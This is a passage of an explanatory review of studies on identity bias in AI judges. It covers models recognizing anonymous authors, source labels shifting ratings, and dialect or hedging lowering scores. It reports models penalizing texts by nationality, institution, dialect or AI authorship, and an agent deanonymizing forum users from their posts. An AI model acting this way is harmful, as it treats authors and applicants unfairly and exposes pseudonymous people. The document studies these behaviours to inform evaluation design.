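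To get a rough idea of how much style contributes, they also had a model rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the meaning. On 398 unpublished reviews by six researchers, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to about 15%. On research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. The models therefore seem to rely heavily on wording to recognize a reviewer, but mainly on content to recognize the author of a research paper. Rewriting can also remove telling details, so style may not account for the whole drop.

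An older benchmark controlled for topic more strictly. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) tested whether models could tell if the same person had written two Guardian articles. Articles by the same author covered different topics, while articles by different authors shared a topic, so a model that relied on topic would do worse than chance. With 100 pairs of each kind, GPT-4-turbo recognized 51% of the same-author pairs, and 74% of the pairs it called matches were correct. That works out to about 67% accuracy overall, compared with 50% for guessing. The other models did little or no better than chance, and one of them, Baichuan2, called almost every pair a match.

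Wen and colleagues also gave models a research paper and asked them to find others by the same author in a pool of about 50 papers by five authors. GPT-4-turbo's first choice was correct 70% of the time, or 53% when the researchers told it to ignore topic, compared with 18% for random guessing. These figures, from only ten groups of authors, suggest that the models of 2024 could recognize style to some extent but did better when they could also use topic. Matching texts from a short list is also much easier than naming an author without one.

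At the other extreme, a model can identify people from biographical facts alone. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent, meaning a model that can search the web and decide its own next steps, on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. These users had linked their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew their real names. The agent worked from a summary of each user's posts, with names and links removed. It correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for the rest. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were right, was 90%.

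The agent saw a summary instead of the posts, so it had almost no access to the users' style. It had facts about their careers, workplaces and interests, and Lermen and colleagues write that their methods rely mainly on what people say. They also warn that their targets were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users, since people who link their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of the users in two smaller sets from Reddit.

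A model judge normally has no web search and reads one text, so the 67% figure is weak evidence about ordinary grading. It is more relevant to judges that can search the web, and to texts such as personal statements, where applicants have to describe their careers. Removing the name from a personal statement does not remove the kind of facts the agent used.

### Why a model's explanation is poor evidence

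Models readily produce explanations of how they recognized an author, but these can be wrong even when the name is right. Claude's explanation for its guess about Piper's film review was that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement, famously love the film, which Piper doubts. ChatGPT's explanation for the application essay was that the writer would clearly go on to explain complex policy ideas for a living.

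Piper thinks that models make up such reasons afterwards, which is plausible given how they work. A model produces a name through calculations over a vast set of numbers, and it has no reliable record of which features of the text determined the result. When someone asks for reasons, it produces a likely explanation for that text and name, and it could often do the same for a different name.

Checking the facts in a model's explanation does not show whether those facts led to its guess. Desai and colleagues had Argon, with web search, check 5,414 claims from models' explanations of their guesses about ICML reviewers, and it found support for 96% of them. But a reviewer may work on the problem an explanation mentions even if that fact played no part in the guess.

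A better test is to change the feature that the model cites and see whether its answer changes. Desai and colleagues did this in a related task, where models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before the arrival of language models. But the dates had little effect on its verdicts about who wrote the prose. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, Opus 5.5 changed at most four of those 190 verdicts, about as many as when they reran the test without changes. The same edit led DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to change 30 of its verdicts on whether a person or an AI had come up with the ideas.

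A model's explanation can help predict whether its guess is correct without showing how the model made the guess. When Fable 5.2 guessed who wrote an ICML review, it was more likely to be right if it cited earlier research or technical reasoning in the review than if it cited the layout. Likewise, if a model judge explains a low score entirely in terms of clarity and evidence, its impression of the author may still have affected the score.

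### What this means for anonymous review

Even with names removed, a model is more likely to recognize famous authors than newcomers, although anonymous review is supposed to stop famous authors from benefiting from their names. In the set of reviews by six researchers, Opus 5.5 named the two most senior people in 66% of their ordinary reviews, and the other four in 23% of theirs.

A newcomer can be at a disadvantage even if the model can't identify them. Suppose that prominent authors write 10% of the papers submitted to a conference, and that a model recognizes 76% of them and nobody else. When it doesn't recognize a paper's author, the chance that the author is prominent falls from 10% to 0.024 / 0.924, or about 2.6%. A model that favours prestige could mark the paper down for that reason alone.

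A wrong name can bias a judgment just as a wrong guess about age can. Gemini attributed Piper's column to Scott Alexander, so if it had been grading the column, his reputation could have affected her score. Mistakes like those about Piper's friends would matter less to a judge with views about a whole circle of writers, because it would still place the text in the right circle.

Some models are more likely than others to name the wrong author with confidence. Only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was the worst at recognizing ICML reviewers, the figure was 5.1%. A weak model is therefore not necessarily a safer judge of anonymous work, since it may recognize fewer authors but confidently misidentify more of them.

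## Experiments that change only the stated source

A model that recognizes an author may still score the text as it would anyone else's. Label experiments test whether knowing the author changes the model's judgment. As in the warehouse applicant example, they keep the text the same and change only the source label, which is usually false.

Models can score the same prompt differently on different runs, so researchers use many texts or many repetitions and compare averages:

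label effect = average score with the label − average score of the same texts without it

Experiments that change only the stated source of a text are easier to run on models than on people. A recruiter who receives the same CV under forty names will notice, but a model keeps no memory between separate requests, so it can score the same text thousands of times.

### "A person from China"

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran the experiment behind the University of Zurich's news release. They asked four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large) for the right position on 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates, the war in Gaza and labour rights. The models each wrote 50 one-paragraph statements per topic, for a combined total of 4,800.

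All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and gave a short reason. Each model rated each statement under ten conditions: one with no source, four with a human source ("a person", or a person from the US, France or China), and five with an AI source (an unnamed LLM, or one of the four models with its country of origin). This produced 192,000 ratings.

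When no source was given, average agreement was mostly above 90%. The label "a person from China" lowered it for all four models. DeepSeek, which comes from a Chinese company, had the largest drop, at 6.18 percentage points. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), DeepSeek's agreement fell by 24.43 points, Grok 2's by 14.22 and o3-mini's by 2.64, while Mistral's drop of 4.51 was not statistically significant. These three topics make up an eighth of the statements but account for about half of DeepSeek's overall drop.

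In the most extreme example, DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the stated author was "a person" and at 0% when it was "a person from China". It explained the first rating by the quality of the argument, and the second by saying that a Chinese person should accept the One-China principle, according to which Taiwan is part of China.

These percentages come from a May 2025 preprint. The version published in *Science Advances* that November, *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, has the same numbers of statements and ratings and the same main finding.

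### Nationality or mismatch

Germani and Spitale suggest that a model expects people to share their government's view, and then judges the statement from that viewpoint. They do not think the models are xenophobic. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) also attributes the Taiwan example to a mismatch between the source and the position, although it mistakenly treats the 85% as a rating given without a source.

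Several results support this explanation. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare was 95% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Its stated reason was that the statement did not fit the American system. DeepSeek's agreement with a defence of press freedom fell from 95% to 20% when the author was described as Chinese. On Gaza, by contrast, the Chinese label slightly raised agreement for DeepSeek and Mistral, and the American label lowered it. On environmental topics, the Chinese label had no visible effect.

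Mismatch may not be the whole explanation, because the Chinese label also lowered agreement on public health and Covid policy, where it is less obvious what view a Chinese author would be expected to hold. The experiment can't settle this, since every statement takes a position that some model considered right. A better test would add statements that match the Chinese government's position, such as one opposing Taiwan's independence. If mismatch explains the effect, the Chinese label should raise agreement with those statements.

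The drop is hard to justify on either explanation. The model was asked for its own agreement, and an argument for independence is no weaker because a Chinese person makes it. If the source counts as evidence, it should probably count in the statement's favour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person from China has a 10% chance of endorsing independence if the case for it is strong and a 2% chance if it is weak, while the figures for people in general are 60% and 30%. The likelihood ratio is then 5 for a Chinese author and 2 for an unidentified one. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the case is strong should end at 83% if the author is Chinese and 67% if the author is unidentified.

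### A Chinese name on newer models

*Same Text, Different Filename* tested whether a Chinese name in a filename changed how three models from late 2026 scored a text. Sergey Popov of Cardiff University took four texts he had written, including an exam answer and an overview of junior chess in Wales, and gave the files names such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_Chen". He asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing from 0 to 10. Each model scored every combination of text and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores.

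On average, a text labelled Chen scored 0.05 points lower than the same text labelled Sergey with Sonnet and Argon, and no lower with Sol. Effects on single texts were larger. Argon gave Chen 0.24 points more than Sergey for the exam answer and 0.35 less for an extract from a book. With Sonnet, the highest- and lowest-scoring labels for the book extract were 0.85 points apart.

The effect of a stated author can depend on how the model receives the file. When the exam answer was part of the prompt, a filename that named Claude as the author raised the average score Sonnet gave from 3.56 to 4.25. When Sonnet opened the file as an upload, the same filename lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. Adding a fixed number of points for each kind of author would not correct such effects, because the right correction differs between texts.

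Popov's results don't contradict those of Germani and Spitale. He asked about writing quality rather than agreement with a political position, and a reader may not assume that someone called Chen is from China. If mismatch causes the drop, we would also expect a small effect here, because governments don't have positions on the topic, junior chess in Wales.

### Were the models unbiased without a label?

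The figure of over 90% in the UZH release is the four models' average rating in the preprint, though it sounds like the share of cases in which they gave the same verdict. The models mostly agreed with the statements, which is unsurprising when every statement is a similar model's view of the right position.

Germani and Spitale's measure of bias cannot detect bias in the unlabelled ratings. They define the bias in a condition as its average rating minus the average rating without a source, so the bias without a source is zero by definition. To detect a bias that the models share, a researcher would need an outside standard, such as pairs of equally good arguments for opposite conclusions.

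The models sometimes disagreed even when the statements had no label. DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok 2's unlabeled statements on Taiwan was 56%, compared with 92% for its own. DeepSeek was presumably reacting to their content, since it didn't know who had written them. But a person who shared Grok 2's view of Taiwan would have received the same low ratings, with or without a name on the text.

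Models wrote all the statements, so a paragraph labelled "a person from China" had none of the vocabulary, examples or turns of phrase that might distinguish a Chinese writer from a French one. The experiment shows that adding a label can bias a judge, but not that removing the label from a real Chinese author's text would prevent the bias.

### Party labels on Austrian manifestos

Political scientists had studied a similar effect in people. In 2018, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed every mention of a party. They then added a party at random to some of them, so that "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for ...". Ten coders judged whether each statement was positive about immigration, negative, or neither.

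In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3. Each model classified all 200 statements without a party and with each of four parties.

| Party label | Change in the chance of "positive" | Change in the chance of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
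| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

The centre-right People's Party label also made negative answers more likely, but the effect was small and was significant in only some analyses. The human coders had reacted to the Greens and Freedom Party labels, but not to those of the two centre parties.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party labels influenced the models more than they influenced people. In an analysis that accounts for differences between statements, the Greens label raised the chance of a positive answer by 46 points for the models and 22 for the human coders. The table's smaller figures come from an analysis that ignores those differences, so they are not comparable with the 22. Part of the gap may be due to the models' consistency. Ten people differ in how they read a vague sentence, and this variation can hide some of a label's influence. The models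 are also old now, and current ones may not react as strongly.

### When a label helps to interpret a text

A coder who takes the party into account is not necessarily making a mistake. A "modern and objective" immigration policy could mean more visas or fewer, and the party's name is evidence of which one the writer meant. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

P(pro | text, party) / P(anti | text, party) = [P(pro | party) / P(anti | party)] × [P(text | pro) / P(text | anti)]

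Here "pro" and "anti" stand for the writer's position on immigration, and the formula assumes that writers with the same position use similar words whatever their party. As an invented example, suppose that a supporter of immigration is twice as likely as an opponent to write the vague sentence, and that the odds of a pro-immigration position are 9 to 1 for a Green statement and 1 to 9 for a Freedom Party statement. The probability that the sentence is pro-immigration is then 95% if the Greens wrote it and 18% if the Freedom Party did, so a careful reader would classify the same words differently depending on the party.

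A party label should change the reading of a clear sentence much less than that of a vague one. If supporters of immigration are a thousand times more likely than opponents to write "We will admit more refugees every year", the probability that the writer supports immigration is over 99% for either party. The label should therefore matter less as the text becomes clearer. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report average shifts across both clear and vague statements, so those averages can't show how much of the effect was reasonable. DeepSeek's reaction to the Taiwan statement was not reasonable by this standard, because the statement left no doubt about its position.

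Even a reasonable use of a party label can spoil the research. Political scientists code manifestos to find out where parties stand. If the coder relies on a party's reputation, the result will partly reflect that reputation, and a Freedom Party that had softened its policy would still look hostile to immigration.

A search tool also has reason to consider the source, because it should prefer a newspaper that checks its facts to one that doesn't. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found that the outlet influenced models' citations on political topics more than the content did. This is a problem to the extent that the models prefer outlets for their politics rather than their accuracy.

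### Texts labelled as AI-written

Germani and Spitale also found that three models rated statements slightly lower when they were labelled as written by an LLM than when they had no label. The drop was 0.85 points out of 100 for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2. These models also lowered their ratings slightly for statements attributed to "a person", while o3-mini raised its ratings for both labels. In the UZH release, Spitale describes the pattern as "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is strong wording for differences of less than one point.

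*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found a much larger discount using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers had GPT-4 write its own version of the story in 30 of those styles. Then 556 people and 13 models compared Queneau's and GPT-4's versions and chose the one that better matched the style. Some saw no author labels, some saw true labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

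| Share of choices for GPT-4's version | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 points and people's by 13.7. The models showed a similar bias when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" instead of naming Queneau, so his fame is unlikely to explain it. In a second experiment with texts by 14 models, the bias was 25.8 points. Who wrote a passage doesn't affect how well it imitates Cockney, so this is ad hominem bias against machine authors.

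These effects are so much larger than those of Germani and Spitale partly because the judges had to choose between passages. Suppose a judge would rate two passages at 7.1 and 7.0, and a human label on the second adds 0.2 points. The label hardly changes the rating, but it reverses the choice. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) measured both choices and ratings, and found that false model names shifted the choice of the best text by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of quality by at most 12.

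Current models still show the discount. In a second experiment with 90 texts written by models, *Same Text, Different Filename* found that all three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower on a 10-point scale when the filename credited an AI instead of a person. Such a small penalty would have little effect on whether a text passes, but it could decide a close contest. Models may also treat their own name differently from a rival's. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges scored the same text higher when its label named them as the author.

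### Real papers with invented authors

Many journals still show reviewers the authors' names (single-blind review), so peer review is a natural place to study labels. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Half of the papers had been accepted. Each prompt contained the full paper and an invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked institutions.

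All nine models favoured the highly ranked institutions, although most comparisons ended in a tie. On accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating to the higher-ranked institution in 25.2% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%. Some reviews mentioned the affiliation openly, and one by Gemini listed an author's affiliation with the University of Lagos as a minor concern because of "potential resource constraints".

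Adding an author changed many of Gemini's decisions in both directions. Compared with its decisions without any author information, Gemini moved 17.5% of papers from acceptance to rejection when the author came from a lower-ranked institution, and 10.3% when the author came from a highly ranked one. It moved 10.3% from rejection to acceptance for lower-ranked institutions and 16.7% for highly ranked ones. The institution's rank accounts for a difference of six or seven percentage points.

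Every model also gave higher ratings more often to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to one with none, and nearly all favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. Gender had smaller and less consistent effects. When the stated authors were affiliated with the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, Mistral Small rated accepted papers higher for a woman in 10.1% of comparisons and for a man in 5.1%, while Gemini favoured men on rejected papers.

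### Bias that the final score conceals

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also looked at ratings before the model settled on one. A model first calculates a probability for each possible rating, and in this experiment the final rating was the most probable one. A "soft" rating averages over all of them:

soft rating = Σ (r = 1 to 10) r × P(r)

Suppose a model gives a 55% probability to a rating of 6 and 45% to a 7 when the author is at a famous university, and 60% and 40% when the university is unknown. Both final ratings are 6, but the soft ratings are 6.45 and 6.40.

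For Ministral 8B, a small model, 94.2% of comparisons on accepted papers were ties in the final ratings. With soft ratings, only 4.8% were ties, and the higher-ranked institution won 68.6% of comparisons. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret this as a strong bias that later training has masked in the final score.

That interpretation probably goes too far. Excluding ties, Ministral favoured the higher-ranked institution in 74% of comparisons by final rating (4.3% against 1.5%) and in 72% by soft rating (68.6% against 26.6%). The soft ratings reveal a preference in many more papers, but that preference is no more one-sided. The percentages count even a difference of 0.01 as a win, so they can't show how large the preference is. Rounding to a whole number is enough to hide it, even if training masks nothing. Still, such a preference would matter to anyone who uses soft ratings to rank papers.

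### Prestige without the difference in country

The lower-ranked institutions in *Justice in Judgment* included universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, and the author names matched the country. None of the highly ranked institutions was in those countries, so the gap may reflect country or ethnicity as well as prestige.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by pairing universities in the same American state, Harvard with Bridgewater State and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. The researchers attached these universities and 40 names to ten *PNAS* papers, and had GPT-4o-mini act as both editor and reviewer. With the real names removed, the model could still identify who wrote six of the ten, so the researchers altered titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

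The editor's quality scores were about 1.0% lower for the less prestigious universities, and the reviewer's were 0.6% lower. The editor's penalty appeared in all three fields and remained significant after correction for the large number of statistical tests. The reviewer recommended rejection 0.5 percentage points more often, from an average of 6.7%, but this result was barely significant. Gender and race changed quality scores by 0.3% or less on average. However, women faced a larger penalty than men at the less prestigious universities, where the gender gap in rejections was 1.6 percentage points greater than at Harvard and Stanford.

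These effects are small and come from one old model, and all ten papers were good enough for *PNAS* to publish. A label is more likely to change the decision on a borderline paper. Adding an author also lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 points compared with an anonymous paper, so a journal that anonymized only some submissions could put those at a disadvantage.

### Is it reasonable to trust a famous university?

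Howell and colleagues argue that prestige can't be informative in their experiment because the paper's content is identical whichever university appears on it. The identical content shows that the lower scores were undeserved, but it doesn't rule out a reason for them. Like Hinman's listener, a reviewer has to take some of a paper on trust, and the model had no information that the researchers had assigned the universities at random. If papers from Harvard contain fewer undetected errors, a reviewer could reasonably trust their data slightly more.

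The results don't fit that defence very well. It implies that the editor's penalty should be largest in biology, where a university's laboratories should matter most, and smaller in economics or politics, where a reader can check more of a paper's reasoning. But the penalty was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7%, compared with 1.1% in biology and 0.5% in the physical sciences. With three or four papers per field, this is only a hint. In any case, a journal that uses double-blind review, in which reviewers do not see who the authors are, has decided not to consider where an author works, and a model that does so is not following the journal's rules.

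Human reviewers also favour prestige. Howell and colleagues describe a randomized trial at a leading economics journal in which hiding authors' identities reduced acceptance rates for people at top-ranked institutions. *Same Text, Different Filename* cites an experiment in which a Nobel laureate's name improved referees' ratings of the same paper, even for clarity of writing. Evidence of gender bias is as mixed for people as it is for models. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) found that neither the authors' gender nor the judges' gender substantively affected scientists' ratings of published papers.

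These studies don't show whether models are more biased than human reviewers, because the two groups assessed different papers. The Austrian manifestos and the Queneau passages do allow a direct comparison, and in both the labels affected models more than people, but neither task is much like reviewing a scientific paper.

### From a stated identity to an inferred one

A model's guess about an author's identity should usually affect its judgment less than a label would, because the guess is uncertain. Suppose a model gives an essay one point less when it is labelled "Republican" than when it is labelled "Democrat". If the essay has no label, and the model is 65% confident that the writer is a Republican and adjusts its score in proportion, the essay loses 0.65 points compared with the Democratic label. An essay by someone the model considers 65% likely to be a Democrat loses 0.35 points,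 so the gap shrinks from one point to 0.3. If the essays made their writers' parties obvious, the gap would be nearly the full point.

This calculation assumes that a model treats an inferred identity the same way as a stated one, which may not be true. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that training against social bias explains why gender had mixed effects and why some models favoured women. If that training mainly teaches a model to be careful when a prompt states the author's gender or race, it may have little effect when only the wording suggests them.

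## Experiments that change the style and keep the meaning

When nobody states who wrote a text, only the writing can bias a judge for or against its author. Researchers test for this bias by showing a model pairs of texts that have the same meaning but different styles, like the two warehouse applicants' answers, without saying who wrote them.

### From recorded voices to matched tweets

*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to the matched-guise test, which sociolinguists introduced in 1960 to measure attitudes that people may not admit to. A listener hears two recordings of the same passage in different accents, or "guises", and answers questions about the speakers. Because the passage is the same, a difference in the answers reflects the listener's attitude towards the speakers' groups. Later researchers used the test to compare AAE with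 SAE, and found that listeners identified AAE speakers as Black more often than chance and applied racial stereotypes to them without knowing their race.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for models and called it matched guise probing. They used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with an SAE translation. In one pair, "I be so happy when I wake up" becomes "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says ... tends to be", and measured how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. If aᵢ and sᵢ are the AAE and SAE versions of tweet i, the association between an adjective x and AAE is:

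q(x) = (1/n) × Σ (i = 1 to n) log [P(x | aᵢ) / P(x | sᵢ)]

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.3% after the AAE version of a tweet and 0.2% after the SAE version. The ratio is 1.5 and its natural logarithm is about 0.41, so this pair links "lazy" with AAE. A second pair with the probabilities reversed would contribute −0.41 and cancel the first. Since the formula compares each adjective only with itself, common adjectives don't score higher just because they are common.

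### The first results and their limits

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which American students chose words to describe ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The five adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead of quoting a tweet, GPT-4's top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

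This contrast and a comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 both suggest that training against social bias works mainly when a prompt states the author's race. OpenAI had also trained GPT-3.5 on people's ratings of its answers. Its associations with Black people were much more favourable than GPT-3's, but its associations with African American English were not significantly better.

The researchers also had the models make hypothetical decisions about the writers. In one experiment, the prompt described a person accused of a crime, quoted a tweet as that person's statement, and had the model choose between "acquitted" and "convicted". In another, the person had committed murder, and the model chose between a life sentence and a death sentence. A preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues,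 2024), separately reports the results for pairs of tweets matched in meaning. The models convicted 67.6% of the AAE writers and 59.1% of the SAE writers, and sentenced 27.3% and 24.3% to death, respectively.

The tweets had nothing to do with a crime, so they gave the models no evidence about one. Even a weak association can change a decision when there is no other relevant information, so these percentages would probably overstate the effect of dialect in a case with real evidence. They do show that dialect alone can change which of two words a model chooses.

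The models linked SAE with occupations such as professor and economist, and AAE with cook, soldier and guard. Across occupations, the strength of the link with AAE accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. Hofmann and colleagues write that the trend held for every model, but the figure for GPT-3.5 was only 2% and was not statistically significant. GPT-4 did not provide the probabilities the analysis needs. The evidence on job prestige therefore comes mainly from older models.

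Other models have different associations. Barnhart and colleagues repeated the probing with Llama 3 8B and found that it linked both the most flattering and the most insulting adjectives with AAE, and neutral ones with SAE. Unlike GPT-4, all of their models had unfavourable associations with African Americans when the prompt named the group. Almost all also linked AAE with less prestigious jobs. This link was clearest when the AAE and SAE tweets had different meanings, so it may come partly from what people tweet about.

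All of these prompts are questions about what kind of person would say something. The results show that a model associates a dialect with stereotypes when it is asked about the speaker, but a model grading an answer is asked about the text.

### Rating the text instead of the speaker

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested something closer to grading. They used the same 2,019 pairs, but asked models to rate the "content" of each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, in six pairs of opposites: intelligence and stupidity, calmness and aggression, sophistication and unsophistication, politeness and rudeness, articulation and incoherence, and determination and laziness. The three main models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and one the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini, presumably OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model gave every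 rating five times, and the researchers kept the most common score.

They measured the difference between the dialects in two ways. The first is Cohen's d, the average difference between the paired scores (SAE minus AAE) divided by the standard deviation of those differences:

d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

Suppose a model rates ten pairs for articulation. The SAE version scores one point higher in five pairs, the AAE version scores one point higher in one, and the other four are tied. The average difference is 0.4 points and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so d is about 0.6. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

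Differences in opposite directions cancel out in d. If the SAE version scored a point higher in half of the pairs and a point lower in the other half, d would be zero even though the wording changed every score. The second measure, the counterfactual fairness gap, therefore ignores the direction:

gap = (1/N) × Σ (i = 1 to N) |SAE score of pair i − AAE score of pair i|

In the example with ten pairs, six differ by one point, so the gap is 0.6 points. Kondapally and colleagues report normalized gaps but do not say what they divided by. If they divided by four, the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, the normalized gap in the example would be 0.15.

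When the models rated each tweet on its own, all three favoured SAE on almost every trait. For articulation, d was between 0.59 and 0.69, about the same as in the example, but for determination it was below 0.2. The normalized gaps were mostly between 0.08 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini, but reached 0.27 for Llama on incoherence.

Llama's larger gaps may be partly noise. Llama was by far the least consistent of the three models across repeated runs, and inconsistent scoring would produce a gap even between two identical tweets. Rating every SAE tweet a second time and measuring the gap between the two sets of scores would show how much to subtract. Random variation matters less for the direction of d, because it should favour each dialect equally often.

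### Why side-by-side rating shows a larger difference

In a second experiment, the models read both versions of a tweet in one prompt and scored them together. The differences generally grew. DeepSeek-V3's d values rose by 52% on average, which would turn a d of 0.6 into one of about 0.9. The average scores show what this means on the five-point scale:

| Average side-by-side score (SAE / AAE) | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.0-mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
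|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.51 / 2.87 | 3.31 / 1.83 |
| Incoherence | 1.93 / 3.14 | 2.80 / 2.22 | 1.84 / 3.24 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 3.13 / 2.82 | 2.89 / 2.30 |
| Stupidity | 1.17 / 1.86 | 1.69 / 2.08 | 1.96 / 2.81 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 1.76 / 2.14 | 2.12 / 3.02 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.48 / 3.20 | 3.03 / 3.00 |

DeepSeek-V3 lowered its scores by almost 1.5 points for articulation and 0.6 points for intelligence. GPT-4.0-mini's incoherence score was an exception because it was higher for SAE.

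A rise in d alone does not prove that the scores moved further apart, because two scores from the same response may share some random variation. Shared variation lowers the standard deviation of the differences, which raises d even if the average difference stays the same. But the counterfactual fairness gaps also grew. AAE tweets received the lowest score for sophistication 2,576 more times than SAE tweets when the models rated them separately, and 4,211 more times when the models rated them side by side.

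In the label experiments, choices revealed more bias than ratings because a small bonus can decide a close comparison. Here, the ratings themselves changed. Kondapally and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison makes subtle differences easier to notice. This is plausible, because style is the only difference between two tweets with the same meaning.

Kondapally and colleagues argue that rating texts side by side resembles hiring, where an employer ranks candidates against each other. But two applicants' answers normally differ in content as well as dialect, which gives a model something else to judge. Dialect could therefore affect a real ranking less than it does in these pairs, where the meaning stays the same, though it would still matter most between applicants who were otherwise evenly matched.

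The two prompts also labeled the scores differently. The single-tweet form asked only for scores of "this content", while the side-by-side form listed the scores under "Person 1" and "Person 2", which may have led the models to rate the writers. Repeating the comparison with the headings "Text 1" and "Text 2" would show whether the headings affected the scores.

Side-by-side rating may not always increase the bias. Two other versions of Llama also favoured SAE, but rating the tweets side by side did not consistently widen the difference. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 40% of the prompts with a single tweet and 11% of those with a pair, so its results in the two experiments come from partly different sets of tweets, which makes them harder to compare. All of these models are old, and the best models of late 2026 may not show differences of the same size.

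### Naming the dialect

Kondapally and colleagues then told the models which tweet was in SAE and which was in AAVE, another name for AAE. In side-by-side rating, these labels increased the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini, but in single rating they made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama less biased. The paper's summary that labels make the bias worse therefore holds mainly for side-by-side rating.

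Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models were more favourable when the prompt was explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues' explicit prompt named a race and left out the tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues' prompt named a dialect and included the tweet. A model that has learned to describe Black people favourably may not treat "written in AAVE" as a mention of race, and the label may only draw its attention to the non-standard grammar. A third condition that states the writer's race and includes the tweet would make the two results easier to compare.

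The template for labelled pairs puts the SAE tweet first. If the researchers never reversed the order, some of the difference may also come from a preference for whichever text the model reads first.

### Hedged answers in job interviews

Style can also suggest a writer's gender or first language. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested hedging, the use of phrases like "I think" and "perhaps" to soften a statement, in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*. They collected 100 interview questions for software engineers and paired each with a hedged answer and a confident one. Seven models then scored simulated interviews of ten random questions, 20 times for each style. Scores ran from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that the candidate met the requirements.

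Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28, so on average only the confident answers met the requirements. Every model scored the confident answers higher, by 0.41 points for a small DeepSeek model and 1.30 for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper reports that hedged answers scored 25.6% lower, but this divides the difference by the hedged score. Relative to the confident score, the drop is about 20%.

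These figures are weak evidence of bias. First, the models were instructed to judge "clarity, relevance, and depth", and a direct answer may well be clearer. Second, the two answers in a pair don't always have the same content. When asked how they balance several projects, both candidates talk about prioritizing by urgency and impact, but only the confident one mentions task management software. When asked about their greatest strength, the hedged candidate names "one of my strengths", which doesn't quite answer the question.

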